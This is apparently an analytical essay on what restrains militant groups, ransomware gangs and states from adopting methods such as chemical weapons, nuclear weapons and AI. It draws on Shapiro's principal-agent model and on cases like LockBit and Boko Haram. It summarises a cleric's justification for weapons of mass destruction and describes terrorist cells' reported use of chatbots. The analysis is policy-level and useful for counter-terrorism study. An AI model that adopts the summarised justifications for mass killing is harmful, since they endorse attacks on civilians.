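The evidence that supporters have kept militants from using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is weak. Yet these weapons look like the clearest case for such restraint, since they kill indiscriminately and most people find them abhorrent. States have their own taboo against chemical weapons, backed by treaties and the threat of retaliation.

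In 1998 bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, and al-Qaeda had by then been seeking nuclear material for several years. A full legal defence came only in May 2003, from the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd. Jihadica's *Nasir al-Fahd’s Ruling on WMD* divides his argument into two parts. In the first, al-Fahd argues that Muslims may strike an enemy with the weapons that enemy uses against them, and that they may kill some ten million Americans because America had, by his count, killed that many Muslims directly or indirectly. Jihadica points out that this does not justify using weapons of mass destruction, because by al-Fahd's own principle the Americans would have to have used them first. The second part is meant to justify their use even if the Americans had not. In it, al-Fahd cites reports that the Prophet accepted the unintended deaths of women and children,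 the burning of enemy land, and the use of a catapult, which kills indiscriminately.

Al-Fahd then answered the objections he evidently expected from Muslims, the kind that could damage a group's legitimacy. He argued that the rule against killing women and children lapses when fighters cannot tell them from combatants, that one may commit evil to prevent a greater evil, and that the certainty of some Muslims dying could not delay a necessary jihad. Stenersen notes that writers often use the ruling to illustrate al-Qaeda's intentions. But it came years after the network's leaders had made up their minds, so it is better evidence of how jihadists could justify the weapons than of why al-Qaeda wanted them.

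In 2003, al-Qaeda reportedly cancelled a poison gas attack on the New York subway. Suskind's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway* says al-Zawahiri called it off when a cell was within weeks of releasing the gas. Vice President Dick Cheney asked whether American pressure had forced the cancellation or whether al-Zawahiri thought the attack too small to follow those of September 2001. Neither explanation involves offended supporters, and the second suggests almost the opposite, that al-Zawahiri feared disappointing an audience that now expected something enormous. The plot may also have been less advanced than Suskind thought. ABC News' *Questions Surround Alleged al Qaeda Cyanide Plot* cites law enforcement sources who said there was no evidence of a cell in the United States ready to carry it out.

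A UN panel of experts concluded in January 2004 that only technical difficulty kept al-Qaeda from using weapons of mass destruction, according to Hudson Institute's *Global Jihad and WMD*. That is probably too strong, because nobody outside the leadership could rule out other reasons. Still, al-Zawahiri supervised work on biological weapons before 2001, and in 2005 he objected to filmed beheadings because Muslims disliked them. He seems to have assumed that many Muslims who were repelled by the killing of a hostage would accept mass killing in America. Forecasters therefore need to consider who the victims would be as well as which weapon would be used.

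The Islamic State repeatedly used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017. International investigators held it responsible for attacks on the Syrian towns of Marea in 2015 and Umm Hawsh in 2016. Its audience did not prevent the attacks but may have affected how it presented them. Although the group filmed much of its violence, it seems to have made little of its chemical weapons in propaganda. It may have thought the attacks would remind Sunni viewers of the Syrian government's gas attacks on Sunni towns, or the attacks may have killed too few people to be worth publicising. The programme appears to have ended when the group lost Mosul and its workshops in 2017, and there is no sign that anyone had been persuaded to stop.

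Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed at least 12 people, had almost no outside supporters to offend. It had sought public support in 1990, when its leader, Shoko Asahara, and other members stood for parliament and lost badly. Afterwards the movement became more isolated and hostile. It got its money and labour from members who lived largely cut off from their families, and it was not fighting for an ethnic group or population that could disown it. Its only important audience was its own members. Asahara kept the weapons programme secret from most of them, and the movement denied responsibility for the Tokyo attack. When it had released gas in the city of Matsumoto nine months earlier, police at first suspected a local resident, so Aum's first deadly attack did not damage its reputation.

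The case of Aum supports the idea that isolation removes a restraint, but it does not show how strong that restraint would have been. Aum also had wealth, trained scientists and years without police attention, which most isolated groups lack.

### Al-Qaeda's patience and the Islamic State's haste

Harmouch's article in Asia Times compares the two movements' approaches to AI, and the rivalry it describes is much the same as the one over beheadings. She attributes al-Qaeda's patience and the Islamic State's haste to organisational culture. The history of the beheading videos suggests another explanation, that each movement is trying to please a different audience.

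Al-Qaeda wants the sympathy of ordinary Muslims, who might see a movement that relies on chatbots as ignorant or impious. The Islamic State appeals to young people online and gains by adopting new tools first. If these different audiences explain the contrast between the groups, the two should differ in their public use of AI but behave much alike in private. If culture explains it, al-Qaeda's members should also be slower to use AI in private, because they would share the movement's patience.

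The little evidence on private use does not show that al-Qaeda has been slower to adopt AI. In May 2026 Indian investigators filed charges over a car bombing that killed 11 people in Delhi in November 2025. They alleged that an engineer in the cell, which they linked to al-Qaeda's branch in the Indian subcontinent, used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. This is only weak evidence against the idea that al-Qaeda's culture slows its adoption of AI, because it is an accusation about one cell whose members may have picked up the habit as students or at work.

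Public use of AI also fits the audience explanation poorly. By 2023, outlets that support al-Qaeda were circulating images that were probably AI-generated. In 2024 the al-Malahem Electronic Army, which has links to al-Qaeda, published a guide called *Amazing Ways to Use AI-Powered Chatbots*, about a year before the Islamic State's Afghan branch printed its own advice. Al-Qaeda is also not the only movement that responds to criticism. The Afghan branch withdrew its claim that learning about AI was a duty after rivals ridiculed it.

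Harmouch's strongest evidence is the series on war that the pro-al-Qaeda Anaziat Foundation published in 2025. One of the translated texts examined AI and the future of war, another discussed whether strategists should take the philosophy of AI seriously, and two debated whether AI could change war's nature. The rest criticised the belief that better technology wins wars. The foundation never condemned AI. Few ordinary sympathisers would care about such essays, so a wish to please them doesn't explain the series well. Culture explains it better, but the series is the work of one outlet, and a few enthusiasts could have produced it.

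The contrast is mainly in what the groups say, and it may also reflect age. Harmouch notes that the Islamic State's supporters are younger and more used to digital tools. Culture and audience are also hard to separate over a long period. Al-Qaeda's leaders saw their support fall because of the violence in Iraq, and they have repeated that lesson for twenty years, so it has become a habit.

Somalia would allow a better test. Clarke and Broekaert report that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate, governs much of the south, while the Islamic State's branch there has only a few hundred fighters. Both face American air strikes. If culture is decisive, al-Shabaab should be slower than the Islamic State's branch to use AI in private planning as well as in propaganda. If its audience is decisive, al-Shabaab should hold back only where the people it rules can see it using AI. The difference in size would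 complicate the comparison, since a large organisation can afford specialists.

### Which uses of AI an audience can restrain

An audience can restrain a group's use of a method if the act is visible, people can attribute it to the group, and the group depends on those who object. Few uses of AI meet all three conditions.

| Use of AI | Visible to the audience | Attributable to the group | Dependence on those who object |
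|---|---|---|---|
| Private research, planning and coding | Rarely, and usually after an arrest or defection | Sometimes, once police or former members talk | Low, as few supporters seem to object |
| Translating official statements | Hardly, unless the translation is bad | Yes | Low to moderate |
| Religious guidance written by AI | Only if someone detects it | Yes | High for groups that claim scholarly authority |
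| Presenters and images in official propaganda | Yes | Yes | Moderate to high |
| Anonymous fan videos | Yes | Only to a loose movement | Almost none |
| Forged recordings meant to deceive | Only if someone exposes them | Often not | High if the group has deceived its own supporters |
| Drones that select targets among civilians | The deaths are, though AI's part may not be | Usually | High where the group lives among or governs the victims |

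The ratings are judgements based on the cases above, because nobody seems to have measured how supporters react to each use. The conditions fail most clearly for private use, which is also where AI is most likely to help with an attack. People who condemn a bombing do so because of the deaths, and learning that the bomber consulted a chatbot would add little to their anger. Fear of losing legitimacy may still prevent such an attack, but because of the victims or the weapon, as it would have before AI.

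AI use does not always stay secret. Chat records now appear in criminal cases, and Juelich's interviews have made Boko Haram's use of AI widely known. Researchers can therefore look for reactions from the movement's supporters and rivals, who could not respond while the units were secret. If they say nothing about its reliance on American chatbots, the forecaster can be more confident that private use does almost no damage to legitimacy.

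An audience's judgement might matter most for armed drones. A group that governs territory needs its people to pay taxes, supply fighters and not inform on it, and a drone that kills the wrong villagers would put all of this at risk. Clarke and Broekaert, introducing a chapter by the researchers Peter Bergen and David Sterman, stress that strategy and politics, as well as what drones can do, help explain which groups adopt them. A group trying to win over a population has reason to avoid indiscriminate weapons, but one that wants to impress potential recruits abroad could gain by being the first to show an autonomous attack. Outbidding among rival groups would then reward the use that local people feared.

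AI also makes attribution less reliable. Militants linked to al-Qaeda have already warned each other that deepfakes, convincing forgeries of a person's face or voice, could infiltrate their discussions. An enemy could forge an atrocity so that a group is blamed for something it never did. A group could also dismiss genuine footage of its crimes as AI-generated. Many Islamic State sympathisers refused to believe reports of its massacres in 2014, before they could plausibly claim that AI had generated the evidence.

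## Affiliates that adopt without permission

A leader who decides that a method is reducing support for the group will find it hard to make distant members give it up if they live in another country, raise their own money or work under names the leader has never checked. A ban from the centre therefore shows what leaders want, but it does not necessarily mean that affiliates comply.

### The leader's problem

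Jacob Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* examines how leaders of covert groups control their members, and whether their methods create weaknesses that governments can exploit. To control members, a leader has to tell them what to do, find out what they did and punish those who disobeyed. This takes messages, records or meetings, which the police can intercept, seize or watch. A leader who communicates less makes the group safer but leaves its members freer to do as they please.

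*Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro 2008) had already modeled the problem mathematically. A leader knows which target would best serve the cause. The operative who will carry out the attack does not, and would in any case prefer a target at a distance d from the best one. If the leader stays silent, the attack succeeds with probability l. If he sends instructions, the government is more likely to discover the plot, and the probability of success falls to h. The leader therefore sends instructions only when the operative's own guess would be far from the best target.

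Disagreement also makes the leader's instructions less believable. If he names the best target honestly, the operative will choose one at distance d from it. The leader would then gain by misstating the target by d in the opposite direction, but the operative would expect this and adjust again. The leader can therefore credibly give only a rough range, which becomes vaguer as d grows. Shapiro concludes that leaders exert more control when hitting the wrong target would harm them more, and less when they disagree more with their operatives.

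He expects disagreement to be common. People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful, and members in hiding know less than their leaders about how the public sees their attacks. Isolated cells can also come to value action for its own sake.

Shapiro tested the model on 109 documents that American-led forces captured near Sinjar, Iraq, in October 2007. The documents came from a unit of the Islamic State's forerunner. Anyone who received money had to sign for it, then sign again to show how he had spent it. One memo told local leaders to send in their information every week on a USB stick and, because of the risk, to keep none of it. Yet the unit continued to keep lists of fighters, including those who had come to die in suicide attacks. Its financial reports became more frequent and more detailed in early 2007, when the group was losing local support and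 had more reason to restrain its men. Shapiro acknowledges that the documents are not a random sample, but they show leaders accepting a danger they understood in exchange for control.

Al-Qaeda avoided much of this problem before September 2001, when it could work fairly openly in Afghanistan. According to Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015), Shapiro treats this case as an exception because terrorist groups can no longer operate as securely.

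### The affiliate's calculation

Shapiro then extended his model to include punishment, which deters an operative only if the penalty and the loss of any future role in the group together outweigh what he gains by disobeying. The leader must also benefit enough from a more obedient replacement to make punishing worthwhile. Otherwise, the operative knows that the leader won't carry out the threat.

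Shapiro's leader can see which target the operative attacked, but a leader may never learn that somebody has consulted a chatbot. Allowing for this, an affiliate will adopt a forbidden tool when

G > p × C + L

Here G is what the affiliate gains from the tool, p is the chance that the centre finds out and punishes it, C is the harm the punishment would do to the affiliate, and L is the standing it expects to lose with its peers and supporters. If expulsion would hurt an affiliate ten times as much as the tool would help it, and it expects to lose no standing, it will obey only if it thinks the chance of expulsion is above 10 percent. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the inequality helps to show why the same ban can work in one place and fail in another.

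An affiliate that adopts a method without permission gets the benefit, while the wider movement may bear much of the harm. A commander who wins a local battle with a shocking method gets the victory, but the movement's leaders have to answer for the method to supporters elsewhere. Affiliates can therefore break a rule even when they accept its purpose. The benefit of using AI may be modest, but it takes little effort, and a propagandist can also win attention by being the first to use it.

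The chance of punishment depends on detection and on the leader's willingness to act, which can be lacking even when the offence is obvious. David Ervine, a former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a loyalist paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that an admiral needn't worry about a sailor coming off watch and shooting him, but that his own "admiral did have that concern."

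AI may make detection harder, because an affiliate that can ask a chatbot for advice has less need to ask the centre. Broekaert and Clarke expect chatbots increasingly to replace "virtual planners", the Islamic State members who coached attackers online. They suggest that this could ease the trade-off Shapiro describes, since the group would communicate less and so expose itself less. But the centre would lose some influence, because it could no longer withhold advice from an attacker whose plan it disliked. If the attacker ran a model on his own computer, neither the police nor the centre would see his questions.

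Punishment for adopting AI without permission ranges from death to almost nothing. A commander living in his leader's camp may risk his life, while an anonymous supporter who loses an account can open another. Hisad, who made the AI newsreader videos in 2024, faced only complaints. A ransomware affiliate may lose access to one gang's software and then join another gang.

An affiliate's standing can matter even when formal punishment is impossible, but it does not always give the affiliate a reason to obey. An affiliate that shocks older supporters may impress younger ones. In that case L is negative, and the affiliate has another reason to defy the ban.

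### Experiment first, approval later

Jihadist groups have often left it to people on the periphery to try new methods. Broekaert and Clarke find that fighters test a technique in battle, or supporters try it online, and the groups approve it in official propaganda only later. The Afghan branch's guidance on AI fits this pattern, as it came nearly two years after supporters began using the tools.

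Such retroactive approval may suit leaders. In Shapiro's model, the leader knows more than the operative about which attacks help the cause, but the person using a new tool usually knows more about whether it works. Leaders who wait can let supporters find the faults and bear the consequences, and can disown an experiment that offends people. If it succeeds, a ruling approving it makes the leaders look as though they were in charge all along.

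If leaders wait and then approve a tool, members will see that those who used it without permission won approval while those who obeyed gained nothing. They will expect the same next time and take a later ban less seriously. Observers can also learn little from the approval about when use began or whether it will grow. They can judge its effect by whether behaviour changes afterwards, for example if members who had abstained start to use the tool.

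Broekaert and Clarke report that the Islamic State's official media also appear to have used AI, for images and translation. If so, the centre's own staff, and not only its affiliates, adopted AI while the centre said nothing publicly about whether they could. The centre may have chosen to stay silent, or the media staff may have treated AI as ordinary software that needed no ruling.

Standing (L) may have restrained a branch without formal punishment. Al-Azaim, the Afghan branch's publisher, withdrew its claim that AI was a religious duty, possibly in response to mockery from other jihadists. The centre could also have privately ordered the withdrawal, and outsiders would have seen the same short retraction either way.

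### Shekau and the Islamic State

In March 2015 Abubakar Shekau, who had led Boko Haram since 2009, pledged loyalty to the Islamic State, which made him head of its new West African province. In August 2016 the Islamic State replaced him with Abu Musab al-Barnawi, a son of Boko Haram's founder. *Boko Haram Beyond the Headlines* (Zenn, Kassim and colleagues, 2018) traces the quarrel to disagreements over when a Muslim may declare other Muslims unbelievers and whom fighters may kill.

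Shekau's critics accused him of killing Muslim civilians without justification. Ansaru, a breakaway group, made the accusation publicly in June 2012, long before the Islamic State was involved. In an audio recording that became public in August 2016, Mamman Nur, once the third most senior figure in the movement, accused Shekau of breaking the Islamic ethics of war and of executing his own followers for trivial offences. He told Shekau that he and others had left because "we cannot tell you the truth while we were close to you".

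Nur had a strong motive to discredit Shekau, his rival, but his account resembles a counterintuitive result in Shapiro's model. If a leader finds punishment so easy that he gets rid of even those who behave well, members have no reason to behave well, and communication inside the group breaks down. Disagreeing with Shekau was apparently so dangerous that the critics among his commanders moved out of his reach before they spoke.

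Boko Haram also sent women and girls to carry out bombings at a time when the Islamic State strictly prohibited violence by women. In her chapter for Zenn and colleagues, Elizabeth Pearson argues that the prohibition served the Islamic State's plan to build a state in which men fought and women did not. Boko Haram had no similar plan and gave no consistent religious justification for its bombers. Pearson adds that both groups bent their own rules when it suited them.

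The bombings by women cannot by themselves explain why the Islamic State removed Shekau, because Boko Haram was already using female bombers in 2014 and the Islamic State accepted his pledge anyway. It may have hoped to change him, or cared more about announcing a province in Africa. By August 2016 it also had an alternative in al-Barnawi and Nur, who had their own following and favoured gentler treatment of Muslim civilians. This meets Shapiro's condition for a credible threat of punishment, which is that the leader has somebody better to put in the offender's place.

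Shekau lost his title and many of his fighters as punishment, but he went on fighting under Boko Haram's old name. He did not need the Islamic State's money or permission. Boko Haram received several million dollars in 2016 and 2017 from exchanging kidnapped schoolgirls and from other ransoms, and both factions had heavy weapons, some of them stolen from Nigerian barracks. His faction continued its bombings and still claimed loyalty to the Islamic State, which no longer recognised it. Shekau died in May 2021, when fighters from the recognised faction, ISWAP, attacked his base. So for almost five years, the Islamic State's decision restrained only those who had chosen to follow al-Barnawi.

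Zenn and colleagues also quote the Nigerian journalist Ahmad Salkida, who had met Shekau. Salkida wrote in early 2018 that Shekau had thousands of followers whom "even he can no longer keep in line". Shekau, who had defied his own superiors, was struggling to control his subordinates.

### Hospitals and ransomware gangs

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many ransomware gangs work like franchises. A core team writes the software, runs the websites and handles much of the administration, while affiliates break into networks and usually keep 60 to 80 percent of each ransom. The core team sets rules about which victims affiliates may attack, partly because attacks on certain victims attract the police.

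LockBit, for several years the most damaging of these gangs, did not ban attacks on medical institutions but told affiliates to carry them out "very carefully and selectively", according to teiss' *LockBit apologises for ransomware attack on SickKids, releases free decryptor*. On 18 December 2022 an affiliate attacked the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. LockBit apologised, gave the hospital a free tool to unlock its files, and said the affiliate had broken its rules and was no longer in its programme. *LockBit 3.0 gives Sick Kids free decryptor* (2022) noted that the group did not explain why it took 13 days to provide the tool. By then the hospital had restored half of its priority systems.

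LockBit lied about expelling the affiliate. British police and their partners took over the gang's systems in February 2024, and the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that the affiliate had stayed active until then. After the apology he built 127 more attacks, negotiated with 50 victims and received several ransoms. The agency wanted to destroy LockBit's reputation, but it based its account on the gang's own records.

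Those records also suggest why LockBit kept him. They list 194 affiliates, of whom 148 built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, an average of about 47 each. Up to 114 of the 194 never received any money. He built 127 attacks and collected ransoms, which made him unusually valuable, and a new recruit would probably have earned LockBit nothing. The gang could announce his expulsion at no cost, but actually expelling him would have lost it more than it gained.

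The hospital rule therefore worked mainly as publicity. LockBit's software was used against more than 100 hospitals and healthcare companies, though the rule was too vague to tell how many of these attacks broke it. The gang's apology shows that its leader thought an attack on sick children could hurt his business. He was willing to give up one ransom, but not a productive affiliate, to limit the damage.

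### The forums' ban

The ransomware gang DarkSide had promised a stricter rule in May 2021, after it attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. It said that it wanted money, not trouble for society, and that it would "check each company that our partners want to encrypt" (Krebs on Security, 2021). The promise implies that it had not checked every company before. DarkSide shut down within days, before anyone could see whether it would keep the promise, after announcing that it had lost control of some of its servers and money.

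The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads* reports that XSS, one of the leading Russian-language forums, banned ransomware advertising. Exploit followed a day later, and a third forum, RAID, within hours. The XSS ban covered affiliate programmes, rentals and sales of the software. *Russian-language hacking forum bans ransomware-related ads* quotes the XSS administrator giving "Too much PR" as a reason. He was more worried about attention than morality, though he also called the ransomware community greedy and toxic.

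Ransomware operators partly complied. Two large gangs, REvil and Avaddon, stopped advertising and relied on existing partners and personal recommendations. They also promised to spare healthcare, education and government networks. Two smaller gangs without established partners and contacts appear to have closed. ReliaQuest's *How has forum life adapted to the recent ransomware ban* found that open trade in ransomware services had largely disappeared from the forums, although members still discussed related subjects, such as what to do with access to hacked networks intended for ransomware affiliates. Infosecurity Magazine reported that ransomware criminals were most likely still on the forums, using other names and coded language.

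The administrators could enforce the ban on advertising because they could easily see and delete advertisements, but they could not do the same with private deals between members. The ban has lasted in this limited form. Rapid7 reports that XSS and Exploit still forbid discussion of ransomware, but that after the authorities seized RAMP, a forum where ransomware gangs did business, a new forum with paid entry openly allowed it. The ban moved the trade to places that are harder to monitor, which may have slowed newcomers more than established gangs.

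### ALPHV lifts its own limits

ALPHV, also called BlackCat, recruited people from several earlier gangs, including DarkSide and REvil. People who had worked under one gang's promises could therefore continue working under another's rules. By late 2023, ALPHV had attacked more than 1,000 organisations.

On 19 December 2023 the FBI disclosed that it had infiltrated the ALPHV gang and had a tool that could unlock the files of more than 500 victims. Krebs on Security (2023) reports that ALPHV responded by removing all its rules except the one against attacks in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet countries that includes Russia. Affiliates could now attack hospitals and nuclear power plants, and would keep 90 percent of each ransom.

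Government agencies soon saw a change in the victims. *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory that the American cybersecurity agency CISA updated in February 2024, reports that healthcare was the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims the gang had named since mid-December. CISA and its partners thought this was probably a response to the gang's encouragement. The figure covers only victims whose data the gang leaked, and the affiliates who stayed after the FBI's operation may have been more reckless than those who left. Still, the change suggests that the old rule had restrained some affiliates, since lifting it should otherwise have made little difference.

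In February 2024 an ALPHV affiliate, following the gang's revised rules, attacked the American company Change Healthcare and disrupted the supply of prescription drugs across the country for weeks. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that on 1 March an address linked to the gang received about $22 million. Two days later the affiliate, who called himself Notchy, complained on RAMP that ALPHV had kept all the money and suspended his account. He still had the stolen data. The gang then shut down and blamed the police, but security researchers concluded that its leaders had stolen their affiliates' commissions.

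LockBit did much the same after the police operation against it that February. Its leader allowed attacks on hospitals and other formerly banned targets but kept the rule on the CIS, according to HIPAA Journal. Shapiro found that many militant groups tightened control in response to government crackdowns, but these gangs loosened it, probably because frightened affiliates could easily leave for a competitor and the gangs needed to win them back.

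Both gangs kept the rule against attacking Russian companies, which protected their leaders. Russia has largely tolerated cybercriminals who attack foreigners, and a gang based there could lose that tolerance if an affiliate attacked a Russian company. Attacks on Toronto hospitals put the leaders in much less danger. State contractors may face similar limits, since they too depend on a government's goodwill.

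### When the centre does the pushing

Affiliates also resist methods that leaders want them to use. In mid-1999 Abdullah Sungkar, the leader of the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah, ordered one of its regional commands to send fighters to Ambon, where Christians and Muslims were killing each other. The command had the same information as Sungkar, but members told Shapiro that it resisted for several months because it saw the conflict as political, between local people and migrants.

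By the same inequality, an affiliate will refuse a tool the centre wants it to use if the burden of using it outweighs the likely punishment and loss of standing. A commander can also refuse quietly by accepting a laptop, attending the training and carrying on as before, and the centre may not notice unless it watches him closely.

Money can overcome reluctance. ALPHV raised its affiliates' share to 90 percent to compensate them for the risks it wanted them to take. The Islamic State may have done something similar in Nigeria, where its AI instructors supplied the equipment and subscriptions. The tools solved problems the commanders already had, so the centre had little resistance to overcome. The Afghan branch offered its readers only an argument, and there is no good evidence that the argument itself led many of them to start using AI.

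Pressure from the centre would probably provoke more resistance if the tool helped leaders watch their members. Broekaert and Clarke think it plausible that the Islamic State or its supporters will build more capable bots to give approved advice on doctrine or operations. Such a bot could extend the centre's control without a human adviser. It could also record every question, and an operative would then have the same reasons to avoid it as to avoid the expense forms Shapiro describes. He might use it for religious instruction and ask an ordinary chatbot about everything else.

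### What predicts defiance

The cases suggest that several features make an affiliate more likely to ignore the centre. The examples about AI are inferences, because nobody has yet documented a clear case of an affiliate using AI despite a ban from the centre.

| Feature | Why it encourages defiance | Where it appeared | Likely parallel with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affiliate has its own money and equipment | Expulsion costs it less | Shekau after 2016 | A branch that buys its own subscriptions or runs its own models |
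| The centre cannot see the practice | Punishment is unlikely | Private deals after the forum bans | Questions typed into a chatbot |
| The affiliate is hard to replace | The centre's threats are empty | LockBit's hospital attacker | One of a group's few skilled AI users |
| A rival would accept the affiliate | It can leave without losing much | Affiliates who moved between ransomware gangs | A propagandist with an audience on several platforms |
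| The rule protects the centre's image and not its safety | The centre has less reason to enforce it | Rules on hospitals, compared with the rule on the CIS | A ban on AI presenters, compared with a ban on phones that reveal a camp |
| The affiliate's leader had followers before he joined | Members may stay loyal to him | Shekau in 2015 | A branch with its own scholars and media |

The evidence for the last feature comes from one case, and Shekau was an extreme personality. The evidence for replaceability is better, because LockBit's records show that an affiliate kept his place after the gang claimed to have expelled him. The forums provide some evidence for visibility, because their administrators removed the advertising but could not stop the partnerships.

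All of these cases came to light because somebody broke a rule or complained. Affiliates who obeyed left much less evidence, so we cannot tell from these cases how common defiance is. Shapiro similarly argues that a group may never discipline anyone because its leader's threats work so well that he does not need to carry them out.

An affiliate that defies its parent organisation can still enforce rules on its own members. Al-Shabaab governs territory and could probably ignore an al-Qaeda ruling against AI. Its fighters would find it harder to ignore a ban from their own leaders, who already monitor their phones and internet use. A ban from al-Shabaab's commanders would therefore probably have much more effect in Somalia than one from al-Qaeda's central leadership.

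## Rules, loyalty and taboos in state forces

A state can enforce its rules through courts, prisons, salaries and inspectors, so its forces should find those rules even harder to ignore than al-Shabaab's fighters find theirs. Some states have declined to use weapons that they could afford and knew how to use. Their reasons may include a taboo on the weapon, the habits of a branch of the armed forces, or a ruler's fear of losing control over officers. These norms affect the adoption of AI in quite different ways.

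### Chemical weapons

A taboo is a norm so strong that people think breaking it is shameful even when it would bring an advantage. In his 1997 book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, the political scientist Richard Price asked why poison gas became taboo when shells and bombs, which can kill as cruelly, did not. He traced the taboo to past events and arguments, often accidental, rather than to the nature of gas. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before any army had them in service. The rule also became a mark of "civilised" conduct, and some European states felt less bound by it when fighting people they considered uncivilised. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.

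Defenders of gas once argued that it was more humane than bayonets and shells. Price said in *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, from the American history programme BackStory, that nobody argues that now. He thinks the strength of the taboo against gas owes more to this history than to international law.

The usual alternative explanation is deterrence, the fear of retaliation. It largely explains why the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use their large stocks of gas in battle. It also fits Japan's use of gas in China, which could not reply in kind. It explains American conduct in the Pacific less well. The United States did not use gas on Iwo Jima, where almost 7,000 Americans died in early 1945, although gas would have suited an attack on the island's tunnels and Japan by then had little means of striking back at the United States. President Roosevelt had promised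 in 1943 not to use gas first. Deterrence may still have played some part, since Germany was still fighting and Japan could have used more gas in China.

Price also finds evidence in how violators behave. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s but refused to admit it, and Price thinks the refusal strengthened the idea that such weapons are aberrant. *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price, 2013) makes the same argument about Syria, where both sides denied using chemical weapons.

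Denials show that governments expect to suffer if they are blamed, but not that the norm prevents attacks. If every denied violation counts as evidence for the norm, it is hard to see what would count against it. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* gives reasons to doubt the norm's strength. Western governments discussed military strikes after the 2013 attack on Ghouta but did not carry them out, few of the perpetrators were likely to face prosecution, and the attacks continued. The Islamic State, which did not want other governments to accept it as a legitimate state, used chemical weapons in the same war. The taboo has probably made chemical attacks rarer among states that care about their reputation, but it gives little protection against a government fighting for survival.

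### Nuclear weapons

Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist then at Brown University, told SGI Quarterly, a Buddhist organisation's magazine, that a normative prohibition on using nuclear weapons has developed since 1945. Deterrence seems a strong explanation for why no state has used one in that time, but *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) called that account "either wrong or incomplete".

Her book of the same title compares four occasions when American leaders considered using nuclear weapons: against Japan in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and in the Gulf War of 1991. They used them only in 1945, before the taboo existed. North Korea, China, North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons when they fought the United States, so fear of nuclear retaliation by the enemy cannot explain the other three cases. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, and lost more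 than 90,000 American lives in the two wars, without using nuclear weapons. Official records show that in 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told colleagues that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. His complaint is better evidence that the taboo existed than an official's claim to have obeyed it.

Other explanations fit some of the same facts. The Soviet Union, an ally of North Korea and North Vietnam, had nuclear weapons. Vietnam offered few suitable targets, and early in the Korean War American generals wanted to keep a small stockpile for Europe. In a later article, Tannenwald herself set out a rationalist reading in which a convention against using such destructive weapons is sensible because no state can defend itself against them. If that reading is right, the convention is real but will last only while it serves the states that observe it.

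*Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that rationalists have treated the disadvantages of using nuclear weapons and the credibility of threats to use them as one explanation, and that scholars of norms have neglected how people challenge a norm. These distinctions matter more as nuclear weapons become more precise. A leader who holds back because of the scale of destruction might use a small, accurate weapon, but one who thinks any nuclear use is wrong would not.

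*Atomic Aversion* tested the nuclear taboo on the American public with a survey experiment. Respondents had only a weak aversion to nuclear use, and their answers depended mostly on whether the weapon would be militarily effective. This is evidence against the view that presidents hold back mainly because they fear how voters would react. The experiment did not measure the beliefs of presidents and generals, who are the subject of Tannenwald's strongest evidence.

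No comparable taboo seems to apply to AI in general. Unlike a nuclear strike, an officer's use of a model to summarise a report is invisible to anyone outside the headquarters. A taboo on a weapon could still limit one use of AI, since a government that will not make nerve gas has no reason to ask a model for help making it. That limit would disappear if the government changed its mind about the gas.

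### Iran's ruling against the bomb

Iran's leaders expressed their restraint as a religious ruling. Ali Khamenei, supreme leader from 1989 until American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026, declared nuclear weapons forbidden under Islam. Eisenstadt and Khalaji (2021), in *Iran's Flexible Fatwa*, say he first gave the ruling orally in 2003, soon after the world learned of Iran's secret uranium enrichment, and describe it partly as damage control. According to Ynet's *‘Nuclear fatwa is dead’*, Iran claims that he issued it in the mid-1990s and made it public only in 2003. Iran cited the ruling to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, in August 2005.

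Nobody outside the leadership could be sure what Khamenei's nuclear fatwa covered. The National's *Did Ali Khamenei's nuclear fatwa die with him?* (2026) notes that no clear text was ever public. In some speeches Khamenei forbade making, storing and using nuclear weapons, and in others he seemed to forbid only their use. In the Newsweek opinion piece *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (2026), Isfahani, an opponent of the government, argues that the ban covered only use. That is hard to reconcile with an October 2019 speech in which Khamenei told scientists that making and stockpiling the weapon were wrong because using it was forbidden.

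The nuclear ban's legal force was also doubtful. Shabtab News' *What Happens to Khamenei's Nuclear Fatwa After His Death* (2026) distinguishes a fatwa, a jurist's opinion that need not bind anyone after his death, from a governmental decree, which generally stands until a later leader changes it. Iranian officials had always called the ban a fatwa. Khamenei could also have reversed it while he was alive. Eisenstadt and Khalaji explain that Iran's system prioritizes "regime expediency", the survival of the state, and that its founder, Ruhollah Khomeini, ruled that the state could suspend Islamic observances if its interests required it.

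They also point to an earlier case from the war with Iraq, when Khomeini reportedly issued a fatwa on chemical weapons, though its scope is unclear. By their account, Iran nevertheless made small numbers of chemical shells and bombs, sent some to Libya in 1987 and used others against Iraqi troops.

Iran did not build a nuclear weapon in more than two decades, although it enriched uranium close to the level a weapon needs. Khamenei said in 2021 that nobody could have stopped Iran if it had decided to build one, and that it had not done so because of its Islamic thinking. Analysts who spoke to the New York Times believe he wanted to keep Iran's intentions ambiguous, to deter attack without the dangers of building a weapon. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*, which relayed their view in November 2026, quotes one as saying that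 Iran had "paid for a bomb they didn't have". Either religious belief or strategy would have led Khamenei to stop where he did, so we cannot tell from his conduct which one motivated him.

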